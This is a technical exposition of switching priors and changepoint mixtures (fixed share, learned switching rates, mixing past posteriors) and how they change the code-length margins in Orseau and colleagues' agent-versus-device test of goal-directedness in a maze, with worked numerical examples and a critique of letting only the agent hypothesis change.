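### A learned rate

Instead of choosing one value of α, the observer can average over all of them:

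P(actions) = ∫ P(actions | α) · w(α) dα

As with the average over ε in the static test, this adds another layer to the mixture. Volf and Willems's switching method uses the weight function

w(α) = 1/(π · √(α(1 − α)))

known as Jeffreys' prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. If a sequence of goals has changed m times at n opportunities, its next change has probability (m + ½)/(n + 1). For a sequence that has never changed, this probability is 1/2 after the first step, then 1/4, 1/6 and so on, so it decays like 1/(2t). Each change raises it again.

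Under the learned rate, the total weight of a sequence depends only on how many changes it contains, not on when they occur. With four goals and 100 steps, a sequence with one change takes 9.2 bits more than a sequence with none, whether the change comes after step 1 or step 99. Under the decaying rate, the difference ranges from 2.3 to 8.6 bits, depending on when the change occurs. The learned rate is a better match for a system that may change its goal at any time. But it assumes one underlying rate for the whole run, so it gives no advantage to clustered changes.

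Koolen and de Rooij show that averaging over α adds at most 1 + ½ log₂ T bits to the code length under the best constant rate, where T is the number of steps. This limit is 4.3 bits for 100 steps and 6.0 for 1,000, and it doesn't depend on the number of goals or changes. On a very short run, the extra bits can outweigh the benefit of averaging. In the four-step example, averaging over α takes 5.40 bits, compared with 5.27 for the guess of 0.1.

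Tracking the number of changes makes the method slower than fixed share. After 100 steps with four goals, it needs 400 weights instead of four, and the whole run takes about 20,000 updates instead of 400. A computer does this in a fraction of a second. A million steps would take about two trillion updates.

For long runs, Monteleoni proposed Learn-α, which needs less computation. It runs about √(2T) copies of fixed share side by side, or about 14 for 100 steps, each with its own constant rate, and mixes them with equal initial weights. With 14 copies, the mixture adds at most log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, and the gap between the best rate and the nearest available one adds at most about 0.7 bits. The rates lie closer together near 0 and 1, where a small error in α adds more bits. Orseau and colleagues handle the error rate ε similarly in their switching run, using 50 fixed values from 0 to 1, because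 the switching prior did not combine well with their closed formula for ε.

Learn-α requires the length of the run in advance and a numerical search to find the rates. *Learning the Switching Rate by Discretising Bernoulli Sources Online* (de Rooij and van Erven, 2009) replaces the search with a formula, which sets almost all the rates to the squared sines of equally spaced angles. For 100 steps, the formula gives 33 rates, the lowest of which is 0.0006. The overhead is guaranteed to be at most ½ ln(T − 1) + 2.8 nats for a run of T steps, or 7.4 bits for 100 steps.

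They also designed a version for runs of unknown length, which adds new rates between the old ones as the data accumulate. Its running time is proportional to N · T · √T · log T, but its guaranteed limit on the overhead includes a constant of 23.1 nats and comes to 42 bits at 100 steps. The actual overhead may be far smaller. For runs as short as those in the maze, the full mixture over α is still the simpler choice, since it has the tighter guarantee, doesn't require knowing T in advance and takes hardly any time to compute.

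### Prior costs for 100 steps

The table gives the number of bits needed to specify one sequence of goals, with four goals and 100 steps. It includes the 2 bits for the first goal but not the bits for the actions. The constant and learned rates share weight only with the other goals. The decaying rate is the 1/(t + 1) schedule of Orseau and colleagues, which shares weight with all four goals. Its column assumes that the changes are spread evenly over the run. The last column uses m/99, the constant rate that needs the fewest bits for m changes.

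| Changes | Constant, α = 0.01 | Constant, α = 0.05 | Decaying | Learned | Best constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| 25 | 208.8 | 155.1 | 189.6 | 126.0 | 122.3 |

A constant rate takes the fewest bits if the guess is right, as 0.01 is for one change and 0.05 for five. The learned rate stays within 4.2 bits of the best constant rate in every row. The figures for the decaying rate depend on when the changes happen. Five changes would take 24.5 bits if they followed the first five steps, but 49.9 if they came at the end. In the table, the decaying and learned rates differ by at most 2 bits when there are five changes or fewer, but with 25 changes, roughly one every four steps, the decaying rate takes 63.6 bits more.

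## Changepoint mixtures: starting afresh after each change

Fixed share works only with goals whose predictions do not depend on how long they have been current. A changepoint mixture drops this condition. It cuts the run into segments and fits a fresh hypothesis in each, using only the actions in that segment. Nobody knows beforehand where the cuts belong, so the mixture averages over all of them. A run of T steps has T − 1 possible places for a cut and therefore 2^(T − 1) segmentations. If a cut has probability h at each place, then

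P(actions) = Σ h^m · (1 − h)^(T − 1 − m) · B₁ · B₂ · … · B_{m+1}

The sum covers every segmentation, and m is the number of cuts in each one. B₁ is the probability of the actions in the first segment under a mixture of hypotheses. B₂ is the same probability for the second segment, with all weights and estimates reset to their starting values, and later segments follow the same pattern.

Frans Willems published an early version in 1996 for compressing sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changes at unknown times. Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, count it among the pioneering works on tracking the best expert. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a procedure for computing the sum one step at a time. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching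 Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu arrived at the same procedure independently in 2007.

### Run lengths

The run length r is the number of actions since the last cut. After t actions, r is between 0 and t. For each possible value, the procedure keeps a weight J(r), the joint probability of that run length and all the actions so far.

The prior on segment lengths enters through the hazard, the probability that a segment ends at length τ if it has lasted that long:

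H(τ) = P(length = τ) / P(length ≥ τ)

If the lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is 1/λ at every length. This constant is the h in the formula above, and it corresponds to the switching rate in fixed share.

If a segment begins with the first action, J(0) is 1 and there are no other run lengths yet. Each new action then leads to these steps:

1. For every run length r, compute π(r), the probability that the hypotheses fitted to the last r actions give to the new action. For r = 0 there is nothing to fit yet, so π(0) comes from the prior alone.
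2. Let each segment grow. The new weight of run length r + 1 is J(r) · π(r) · (1 − h).
3. Collect the weight for a reset. The new weight of run length 0 is h · Σ J(r) · π(r), summed over all the old run lengths.
4. Add up the new weights. Their sum is the probability of all the actions so far, and dividing by it gives the probability of each run length.
5. Add the new action to the data behind every run length that grew, and keep an unfitted hypothesis ready for run length 0.

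The new action counts towards the old segment, even if a reset follows. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) calls the method "runlength with prior reset" and puts the reset before the action instead. With a constant hazard, this choice affects how the run lengths are numbered but not the total probability.

The work per step grows with the length of the sequence, since there are t + 1 possible run lengths after t actions. A sequence of 100 steps requires 5,050 predictions, and one of 100,000 steps requires about five billion. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths whenever their combined probability is below a threshold such as 10^−4. The average work per step then depends on the expected run length rather than on t, although the worst case does not improve. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the predictions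 still form a valid code.

They tried the procedure on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, with a hazard of 1/250. The resets matched the abrupt changes in the average reading, which reflect layers of rock. Predictions became less certain right after each reset because the new segment had little data.

### When the two methods agree

With a finite list of fixed goals and a constant hazard h, the changepoint mixture gives exactly the same probabilities as fixed share to all goals. At each step, fixed share leaves a fraction 1 − h of the weight where it is and spreads a fraction h equally over the N goals. If we keep only one of these two parts at each step, the weights restart from 1/N wherever we keep the second part, so the run splits into independent Bayesian mixtures, one for each segment. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*,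 use this to prove a bound on the loss of fixed share. They need only one segmentation, which gives a lower bound on the probability of the run. The changepoint mixture adds up all 2^(T − 1) segmentations, which gives the exact probability under fixed share.

The earlier four-step example, which had two goals and a 0.1 probability of changing to the other goal, can serve as a check. The equivalent hazard is 0.2, since half of the resets lead back to the same goal. The table shows how the run lengths predict the fourth action.

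| Run length before action 4 | Weight before | Probability of action 4 | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.178 | 0.059 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.450 | 0.037 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.722 | 0.280 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.090 | 19% |

The products add up to 0.466, the same probability that fixed share gave to this action. The code length of the whole run is again 5.27 bits. The most probable explanation is a segment that began with the third action, when the actions stopped fitting goal A.

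Fixed share reaches this result with two weights, while the changepoint procedure needs up to four run lengths and a separate pair of goal weights for each. There is no reason to use the slower procedure if the goals are fixed.

### What each segment has to learn

The agreement ends when a hypothesis has parameters to estimate from the data. For an agent hypothesis, these may include the error rate ε, or how strongly the system prefers one balloon to another. For a device hypothesis, they may include a table of reactions. Starting afresh means estimating these parameters again, so each segment adds bits for its parameters as well as for its boundary.

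For a segment of n steps and k parameters, the parameters add roughly

(k/2) · log₂ n

bits, plus a constant that depends on the prior. The half comes from how precisely data determine a probability. With n observations the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, so the data can distinguish about √n different values, and naming one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits.

Averaging over ε, the pattern of errors in a segment of 20 steps with four errors takes 16.63 bits to encode. If the best value, 0.2, were known beforehand, it would take 14.44 bits. The difference is 2.20 bits, close to ½ log₂ 20, which is 2.16. For 80 steps with 16 errors, the difference is 3.17 bits, about one bit more for four times the data. A segment without errors is an exception, because the best ε is then 0, at the edge of the range. With equal weight on all values, the difference in that case is log₂(n + 1), or 4.39 bits for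 20 steps.

According to the formula, separate ε values for five segments of 20 steps need about 10.8 bits in total, while a single ε for all 100 steps needs 3.3 bits. The separate values justify the extra 7.5 bits only if the system's error rate differs between segments.

The formula is unreliable for large tables and short segments. The maze device has 24 contexts with three free probabilities each, so k is 72, and for 20 steps the formula gives 156 bits. The true number is far lower because most contexts never come up and so add nothing. A direct calculation is better for the triangle that circles six times. The device mixture encodes its 24 moves in 17.7 nats. With a cut after the third circle it needs 24.0 nats, because it must learn the same four reactions twice. This unnecessary cut adds 9.0 bits for relearning, plus the bits for the boundary.

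### All the data or only the segment

Koolen and van Erven ask whether an expert selected for one segment should learn from all the data or only from that segment. Standard fixed share treats experts as black boxes that report one prediction per step, so each expert learns from all the data, including stretches where another expert predicts better. In a changepoint mixture, each expert learns only from its own segment.

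Koolen and van Erven illustrate the difference with artificial data in ten segments of 100 steps. Within each segment, the values rise by either 0.1 or 0.3 per step. Each of two experts assumes one of these rates and has to infer the current level. In one data set, every segment starts again from zero. In the other, each segment looks as though its process had been running unobserved since the first step. Experts that learned only from their own segments had by far the lowest loss on both data sets, provided they treated time correctly. For the first data set, an expert had to start its clock at the beginning of the segment, which Koolen and van Erven call freezing. For the second, the clock had to keep running while the expert was not in use, which they call sleeping.

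This distinction doesn't matter for a balloon that stays in place. It would matter for a system that chases moving targets, because a target may keep moving while the system is doing something else.

The obvious way to restrict learning to a segment is to start a new copy of every expert at every step, which multiplies the running time by T. Koolen and van Erven show that this slowdown is unnecessary if each expert is a hidden Markov model with finitely many states. They also point out that if the same pattern runs through all the data and the experts differ only in how quickly they learn it, each expert should learn from all the data rather than only from its own segment.

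The error rate ε could either carry over after a change or start afresh, since a system may make errors at the same rate whatever its goal, or less often with some goals than with others.

### Why the switching run used 50 error rates

Orseau and colleagues do not explain why the switching prior worked badly with their closed formula for ε. The likely reason is that the formula depends on the number of errors, and whether an action is an error depends on the goal. Two sequences of goals that both end with the green balloon may imply different numbers of errors earlier in the run. They would then give different estimates of ε and different predictions for the next action, so the forward recursion cannot merge them.

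Treating each goal as a black box with its own estimate of ε would avoid the difficulty but give poor predictions. In the earlier path, with 20 moves to one balloon and then 20 to another, the best moves for the two balloons never coincide. The second balloon's estimate of ε therefore rises with every move of the first half. When the path turns towards that balloon, the first correct move has a probability of only 1/22. The 20 faultless moves of the second half then take 38.0 bits under that goal, almost as many as the 40 bits for a die, whereas they would take 4.4 bits with a fresh estimate.

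Orseau and colleagues instead ran 50 copies, each with a fixed ε. With ε fixed, the number of earlier errors does not affect the next prediction, and merging works again. Each copy keeps its ε for the whole run, so the mixture learns one error rate for all the goals.

The recursion can also average exactly over a common ε if it keeps a separate weight for each combination of goal and number of errors. For four goals and 100 steps, this takes about 20,000 updates, the same as running 50 copies of fixed share. The exact method is slower than the 50 copies only on longer runs.

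On long runs, however, 50 values are too few. Orseau and colleagues warn that the mixture may get worse after a few hundred steps. Neighbouring values are 0.02 apart, and the uncertainty in the estimate falls below that spacing after about 216 steps for a true error rate of 0.1, or about 600 steps for a rate of 0.5. From then on, the data could distinguish error rates that lie between the listed values.

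The same 50 values could also give each segment its own ε. The hypotheses would then be 200 pairs of a balloon and an error rate, and fixed share would switch between pairs. The computation would be about the same, but each change could add as much as log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits for the new error rate. With one ε for all segments, these bits are added only once per run.

### Infinitely many goals

Goals that form a continuum can't be listed with one weight each. Markovich and Puchkin extend fixed share to this case. At each step, the parameter keeps its value with probability 1 − α and takes a new value from a Gaussian prior with probability α. The chance of drawing the old value again is zero, so every reset changes the parameter.

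Since single values have no weight of their own, the method works with whole segments. Let Z(s, t) be the probability that a fresh mixture gives to steps s to t, and V(t) the total probability of the first t steps. If the loss is code length, their recursion becomes

V(t) = (1 − α)^(t − 1) · Z(1, t) + α · Σ (1 − α)^(t − s) · V(s − 1) · Z(s, t)

where s runs from 2 to t. The first term covers the possibility of no reset, and each term in the sum covers a last reset just before step s. Fixed share over a continuum is therefore a changepoint mixture, with the same growing number of possible segment starts.

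Markovich and Puchkin designed the method to detect changes in a stream of data. They track how much more loss a static mixture has than fixed share, a difference that stays small before a change and grows quickly after it. They use quadratic losses because proper probabilities for their models would require integrals that are slow to compute. This seriously limits the method's use in an agent-versus-device test, because quadratic losses are not code lengths and cannot go into the margin. In their experiments, the procedure did better than one built on Follow-the-Leading-History, one of the methods that add a new predictor to the pool at every step.

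A continuous reward is easier to handle in a finite maze. Suppose the system values the red balloon between 0 and 10 times as much as the blue one. There are only finitely many combinations of best moves, so this range divides into finitely many parts, and the predictions are the same throughout each part. Ordinary fixed share can treat each part as one goal, with a starting weight equal to that part's prior probability.

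### Returning to an earlier goal

A reset erases everything the mixture has learned, so going back to an earlier goal takes as many bits as going to a new one. Bousquet and Warmuth make returns cheaper by mixing past posteriors. Instead of sending the shared weight back to the starting weights, their simplest version distributes it according to the average of all earlier weights:

w_{t+1}(g) = (1 − α) · v_t(g) + α · [v_0(g) + v_1(g) + … + v_{t−1}(g)] / t

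Here v_0 is the vector of starting weights, and the other v's are the weights after each Bayes update. A goal that was current for a long time has a high average weight and gets much of the shared weight. The method needs only the running average, so it stores two numbers per goal. A second version gives recent weights more influence and has a better guarantee, but the two versions performed almost equally well in simulations.

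In their simulation with 20,000 experts, the best expert changed every 200 trials in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Suppose the experts are goals, the loss is code length, and all the weight is always on the current goal. At trial 401, goal 1 becomes current again, having been current in half of the earlier trials. A reset would give goal 1 a weight of α/20,000, whereas mixing past posteriors gives it α/2, which is 10,000 times as much and saves 13.3 bits.

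First visits, however, take more bits than they would with a reset. At trial 201, only the starting weights still support goal 2, and they are one of 200 terms in the average, so the first visit to goal 2 takes 7.6 more bits. Over the whole run, the four returns save 51.7 bits and the two later first visits add 17.3, for a net saving of about 34 bits. Bousquet and Warmuth also describe a variant that reserves a fixed part of the shared weight for the starting weights. If that part is one third, the value they recommend for this pattern, the net saving rises to about 46 bits.

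With the maze's four balloons, there is almost nothing to save, because naming a balloon takes only 2 bits. Even with the reserved third, the same pattern of changes would take about 1.4 bits more than with ordinary resets, since the four returns would save 1.8 bits in total but the two later first visits would add 3.2. Mixing past posteriors is useful when the list of candidate goals is long and the system pursues only a few of them.

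Another simulation shows the same trade-off. The best expert cycled three times through ten of the 20,000 experts. Ordinary fixed share had a slightly lower loss in the first cycle, when each best expert was new, but mixing past posteriors had a clearly lower loss from the second cycle on.

In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth found a Bayesian interpretation of the method. Each hypothesis combines a goal with a schedule of when it is awake or asleep. A hypothesis predicts according to its goal while awake and uses the combined prediction of the awake hypotheses while asleep, so its weight stays the same until it wakes up.

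The schedules also explain the extra bits that had puzzled Bousquet and Warmuth. At every boundary, one goal becomes inactive and another becomes active, and because the schedules are independent, both events add bits. For the seven segments above, the guarantee of Koolen and colleagues for a tuned version of their method is 159 bits, compared with 156 for ordinary fixed share at its best rate. The new method therefore has the better worst-case guarantee only if there are more returns than in this example. The estimated reductions of 34 and 46 bits depend on segments long enough to leave a goal with a high average weight.

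When the system returns to an earlier behaviour, a hypothesis that kept its parameter estimates can also save the bits needed to relearn them. For example, if the system goes back to the red balloon, its error rate may be the same as on the first visit. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) extends mixing past posteriors to experts that learn. Making a separate copy of each expert for every possible set of earlier segments would slow the computation by a factor of 2^T. Koolen and van Erven report that their extension does not increase the running time for experts that are hidden Markov models.

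## What a goal switch does to the verdict

Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior in only one of their runs, in which the path changes direction from one balloon to another. They write that for the other runs, switching gives about the same result as not switching.

### The switching run

The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The paper is inconsistent about the first target. Orseau and colleagues introduce the run as a path towards the magenta balloon, but then say the triangle seems to be heading anywhere except magenta from step 3 to step 19 and later moves away from the blue balloon. Blue is therefore the more likely first target. The code lengths are the same whichever colour is named.

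The text gives neither the length of the path nor the step at which the goal changed. The static agent needed about 1.5 nats per step on the circular path, and at that rate its code length for this run corresponds to about 61 steps. It probably needed somewhat fewer nats per step here, so the path was probably longer than 61 steps.

With four goals and a rate of 1/(t + 1), the sharing step that follows Bayes' rule is

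w_{t+1}(g) = t/(t + 1) · v_t(g) + 1/(t + 1) · 1/4

Every balloon therefore keeps a weight of at least 1/(4(t + 1)), which is 1/84 after step 20.

| Hypothesis | Code length in nats | Margin | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 64.49 | | |
| Static agent | 92.14 | −27.66 | about 10^−12 |
| Switching agent | 30.30 | 34.18 | 1 minus about 10^−15 |

If the goal has to stay the same, the comparison favours the device by 27.7 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one. Allowing the goal to change shifts the margin by 61.8 nats (89 bits), so the comparison favours the agent by 34.2 nats, or about 700 trillion to one. The whole shift comes from the agent's code length, since the device hypothesis is the same in both comparisons.

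The paper doesn't specify whether the static figure uses the closed formula for the error rate or, like the switching figure, the 50 fixed values. The choice hardly matters, because the two methods differ by 0.84 nats for a faultless path of 100 steps and by less for a path with errors.

### The goals along the path

Orseau and colleagues also plot the posterior weight of each balloon at every step. Magenta becomes unlikely from step 3 and even less likely at step 10, when the triangle enters a corridor, but the posterior doesn't yet single out one of the other three balloons as the target. After the triangle turns away from the blue balloon, the new target is again uncertain for a while, and green becomes certain only after the triangle has passed the entrance of the middle corridor.

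Uncertainty about the goal adds very little to the code length, because it adds bits only where the routes to the possible goals diverge. If a corridor leads to three balloons, the next move has the same high probability under all three goals, and therefore under their weighted average. The verdict can therefore strongly favour the agent while the goal is still unknown, and an observer may need to watch for longer to learn which goal the system has than to learn whether it has one.

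### What moves the margin

Letting the goal change shortens the agent's code because fewer actions count as errors, but the prior adds some nats back. The columns show the exact breakdown for the earlier 40-step path, which has 20 faultless moves to one balloon and then 20 to another. The static column treats one of the two balloons as the goal for all 40 steps. The switching column changes the goal from the first balloon to the second after step 20, with the same decaying rate as in the published run.

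| Part of the code length, in nats | Static | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the first goal | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Allowing a change at 39 steps | 0 | 2.67 |
| Changing after step 20 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Encoding the actions | 51.33 | 3.71 |
| Total | 52.72 | 12.17 |

The better fit saves 47.6 nats and the prior adds 7.1, so the margin rises by about 40.6 nats, or 58.5 bits.

Most of the static agent's 51.33 nats come from the 20 moves that don't fit its goal, but the 20 that do fit also add 13.9. Because half of the moves are wrong, the best-fitting error rate is one half. At that rate, each wrong move adds ln 6 = 1.79 nats and each right move adds ln 2 = 0.69, whereas a right move would add almost nothing for an agent that rarely errs. One change of goal therefore makes the whole path look noisy, including the part before the change.

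The published run's net gain of 61.8 nats can be broken down only roughly. If the path had between 60 and 100 steps and the goal changed once, between steps 20 and 60, the prior penalizes this sequence of goals by 7.4 to 8.8 nats. The better fit must then have contributed about 70 nats.

### The overhead when the goal never changes

For a system that keeps one goal, the switching prior only adds to the code length. Under the schedule of Orseau and colleagues, a constant goal keeps at least 1/(T + 1) of its prior weight after T steps, as follows from the product worked out earlier for a decaying rate, so the switching agent's code length is at most ln(T + 1) nats longer than the static agent's. Orseau and colleagues consider this increase rather small.

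The limit is slightly too high, because a quarter of the weight each goal loses in a sharing step returns to it, and the last sharing step comes after the last action. The table compares the limit with the actual weight of a constant goal under the same schedule, and with a constant switching rate of 0.05. All figures are in nats.

| Steps | Limit, ln(T + 1) | Decaying rate, four goals | Constant rate of 0.05 |
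|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.64 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 3.71 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.08 | 51.24 |

Overhead can turn an agent verdict into a device verdict only if it exceeds the static margin. Since the overhead is at most ln(T + 1), the static odds for the agent must have been below T + 1 to one. For 100 steps, that is a probability below 0.99.

The direct run to the magenta balloon had the narrowest margin of any agent verdict in the static test, at 6.85 nats. The limit would reach 6.85 nats only after 943 steps, and Orseau and colleagues write that their paths are usually shorter than a few hundred. Even if the direct run had taken 100 steps, its margin under the decaying rate would be at least 3.49 nats, a probability of 0.97. The 66-step detour to the blue balloon would keep at least 8.4 nats of its 11.5-nat margin. A constant rate of 0.05 is riskier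 on long paths, because its overhead passes 6.85 nats after 135 steps.

A different prior can stop the overhead from growing with the length of the run. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) uses a prior on the number of segments that gives a fixed probability to a single segment. If this probability is one half, the code for a system that never changes its goal is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats longer than under the static agent, however long the run. An agent-versus-device test can get the same guarantee by averaging the static agent and the switching agent with equal weights. The direct run would then keep at least 6.16 nats of its margin, and the switching run would lose at most 0.69 nats of its 34.18.

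### The delay after a change

When the goal changes, the margin falls at first, because the agent hypothesis has to account for the change before it can benefit from the new goal. Suppose there are N goals and the change comes after step t. With the decaying rate, the switch cost is ln(tN + 1) nats. If the agent hypothesis then encodes each new action in g fewer nats than the device hypothesis does, it makes up the switch cost after n steps, where

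n = ln(tN + 1) / g

For example, suppose there are four goals, the goal changes after step 10 and the error rate is fixed at 0.05. At every step, the actual move is best for the current goal and wrong for the other three. The device hypothesis gives each move a probability of 0.6, as it might for a path with fairly regular turns. The switch penalty is ln 41 = 3.71 nats. Each move takes 0.51 nats under the device hypothesis and about 0.10 under the agent hypothesis, half of it for possible errors and half for possible further changes. The agent hypothesis therefore gains 0.41 nats per step, and 3.71/0.41 = 9.05, so it takes ten steps to offset the penalty.

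The full procedure gives the following values for this example. The weight of the new goal is its weight after the Bayes update, and the margin covers all the steps so far.

| Step | Agent's nats for this step | Weight of the new goal | Margin | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.0005 | 1.59 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 3.26 | 0.57 | −1.17 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.99 | −1.29 | 0.22 |
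| 13 | 0.12 | 0.999 | −0.91 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.999 | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.999 | 1.99 | 0.88 |

Two moves are enough to identify the new goal, but the verdict favours the device from step 11 to step 15. It returns to the agent at step 16, and the margin passes its old value at step 20. A static agent with the same error rate would have a margin of −31.9 nats by then.

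The verdict lags because it depends on total code lengths since the first step. From step 13 on, the agent hypothesis predicts every move better than the device hypothesis, but the nats it lost at steps 11 and 12 still count. The margin fell by 2.9 nats, so if the agent hypothesis had led by more than that before the change, the verdict would have stayed "agent" throughout. A temporary device verdict is therefore most likely if the goal changes early, or if the device description is almost as good as the agent description. Orseau and colleagues report the margin of their switching run only at the end of the path, so it is unclear whether the verdict ever switched back to "device".

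van Erven and colleagues found a much longer lag of this kind in a novel. They predicted Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one based on the previous character and the other on the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model was better from then on, but a static mixture went on predicting like the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the two totals were equal. A switching mixture followed the richer model almost as soon as it became the better one.

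The agent-versus-device test lets the goals switch but not the choice between agent and device, because it gives each description a fixed prior weight of one half for the whole run. The final comparison is therefore a static mixture and has the same kind of lag. This is reasonable for judging which description fits the whole observation, but it can mislead an observer who wants to know what the system is doing now.

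How soon the mixture can identify the new goal depends on how different the two goals make the actions. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, review methods for noticing a single permanent change as early as possible while keeping false alarms rare. A test by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. Before each observation, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, where ρ is the prior probability of a change at that step, and Bayes' rule then updates it. This is fixed share with two hypotheses and no way back to the first. The test announces a change once p passes a threshold. If q is the probability of a false alarm and q is very small, the average delay is about

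|ln q| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

D is the relative entropy between the behaviour after the change and the behaviour before it, in nats per step. In the example above, D is 3.77 nats, so the formula gives about two steps even for a false-alarm probability of 0.001.

A change to less distinct behaviour takes much longer to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a simulation in which the average of a noisy signal shifts by one standard deviation, so D is 0.5 nats. With ρ at 0.01 and a false-alarm probability of 0.0056, the average delay was 13.9 steps. The formula gives only 10.2, and they warn that it can be inaccurate unless false alarms are very rare. In another illustration, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation took about 500 observations to detect. Two balloons whose routes share a corridor are an extreme case, because D is zero until the routes part.

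When observations are independent, behaviour before and after the change is known, and ρ is constant, Shiryaev's test has the shortest possible average delay for a given false-alarm probability. Some delay is therefore unavoidable, whatever prior the observer uses.

### What one run can show

Orseau and colleagues conclude that an agent can change its mind and still count as an agent if it does so rarely. The run supports this for one change on one path. It also shows that the choice of prior can reverse a very confident verdict. The prior cannot produce a gain as large as 61.8 nats on every path, since a gain on one path requires losses on others. The gain therefore reflects a real feature of this path, which two goals explain far better than one.

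The run doesn't show how often the test is right. Orseau and colleagues drew the path themselves, with a change of goal in mind, and used the switching prior only where they knew it would help. A fair trial would use the same prior on every run, including the circles, the wall-following path and the random moves, to see whether it also makes devices look like agents. They don't report code lengths for those runs under the switching prior, and nobody seems to have published a repetition of the experiment. They also let only the agent hypothesis change partway through a run, while the device hypothesis had to use one set of reactions throughout.

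The result also depends on the list of goals. Both targets were among the four balloons, so the switching agent could use the right goal before and after the change. If the green balloon had been missing from the list, any move towards it that fitted none of the other three balloons would have counted as an error. On the 40-step path, omitting the second balloon could raise the code length for the actions from 3.7 nats back to about 51. In a real system, the possible goals may be unknown beforehand, and a longer list lengthens the code for each change.

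Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their main target is a different measure, but the switching run illustrates their point, because the verdict reverses while the path and the four goals stay the same. They also point out that it is hard to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time. Similarly, a single goal of approaching the blue balloon and then going to the green one would explain the triangle's moves as well as a change of goal does. This compound goal wasn't on the list, so the test couldn't evaluate it.

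## Giving devices the same freedom to change

In their switching run, Orseau and colleagues let the agent hypothesis change but not the device hypothesis. They justify the agent's freedom by citing research in which people often switched goals partway along a path. They give no reason for denying the same freedom to devices, which also change, for example when a part wears out or somebody enters a new setting.

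This unequal treatment makes change itself count as evidence of agency. Only the agent hypothesis assigns any probability to a change of behaviour, because the device hypothesis allows just one fixed rule. When the behaviour changes, Bayes' rule therefore raises the odds of the agent hypothesis, even if the system has no goals.

### A wall-follower that changes sides

Take a robot that turns right at the first 30 walls it meets and left at the next 30. The simplest device hypothesis has one fixed rule, "turn right with probability p", and averages over all values of p with equal weight. After N turns, n of them to the right, it gives another right turn the probability (n + 1)/(N + 2). The probability of the whole run is

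30! · 30! / 61! = 1 / (61 · C(60, 30))

or 62.6 bits. A fair coin would need only 60.

Almost all of these bits, 57.7 of them, come from the left turns in the second half. The 30 right turns take 5.0 bits together, because the rule soon gives them a high probability. The first left turn has a probability of 1/32 and takes 5 bits by itself. The estimate of p falls slowly from there, and even the last left turn has a probability of only 30/61.

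Now let the device change its rule, with a hazard of 1/(t + 1) after step t, and let it learn a new p after each change. With one change after the 30th wall, each half has probability 1/31, so the two halves take 9.9 bits. The prior probability of a change at exactly this point and nowhere else is

1/30 · 1/31 · 31/60 = 1/1,800

which adds 10.8 bits. The total is 20.7 bits, and the full changepoint mixture, which averages over every way of cutting the run into segments, needs over a bit less. A test that doesn't let devices change therefore makes the device description of this robot about 42 bits too long.

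### Four comparisons

To see how those 42 bits affect a verdict, suppose that at every wall a right turn leads towards a red balloon and a left turn towards a blue one. The agent hypotheses are these two goals, again averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. "Go to the red balloon with error rate ε" makes the same predictions as "turn right with probability 1 − ε", so any given run has the same probability under the agent class as under the device class. The two probabilities remain equal if both classes may change, with the same hazard and a fresh start in each segment. A nonzero margin can therefore only come from giving one class more freedom to change than the other.

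| Comparison | Margin in bits | What "agent" means | What "device" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static agent, static device | 0 | One goal fits the run better than one rule | One rule fits the run better than one goal |
| Changing agent, static device | +41.9 | The system pursues goals, or its behaviour changed | One rule does better than even a series of goals |
| Static agent, changing device | −41.9 | One goal does better than even a series of rules | The system follows rules, or its behaviour changed |
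| Changing agent, changing device | 0 | Goals fit the segments better than rules | Rules fit the segments better than goals |

For the same robot making the same turns, the odds are about 4 trillion to one for the agent if only the agent may change, and just as high for the device if only the device may change.

A comparison in which only one side can change is still informative if the other side wins. When a device with one fixed rule beats a changing agent, letting the device change too could only strengthen the result, apart from a small overhead. In the 2018 switching run, only the agent could change, and it won by 34.2 nats (49 bits), so its win could be due to the triangle's goals, the change of direction, or both. A changing device would reverse the result only if its code were more than 49 bits shorter than the fixed device's, including the bits needed to encode its changes. Orseau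 and colleagues do not report the changing device's code length.

Letting the device change would probably save fewer bits in their maze than it does with the robot's simple rule. The maze device reacts to the cell ahead and the direction of the last move, so "turn right at a wall" is four reactions, one for each direction of travel, and each has four possible actions instead of two. If we count only the turns at walls, the robot's run takes 89.4 bits with one table of reactions and 67.9 bits with a fresh table after the change. The saving is 21.5 bits, about half the saving with a single probability to learn.

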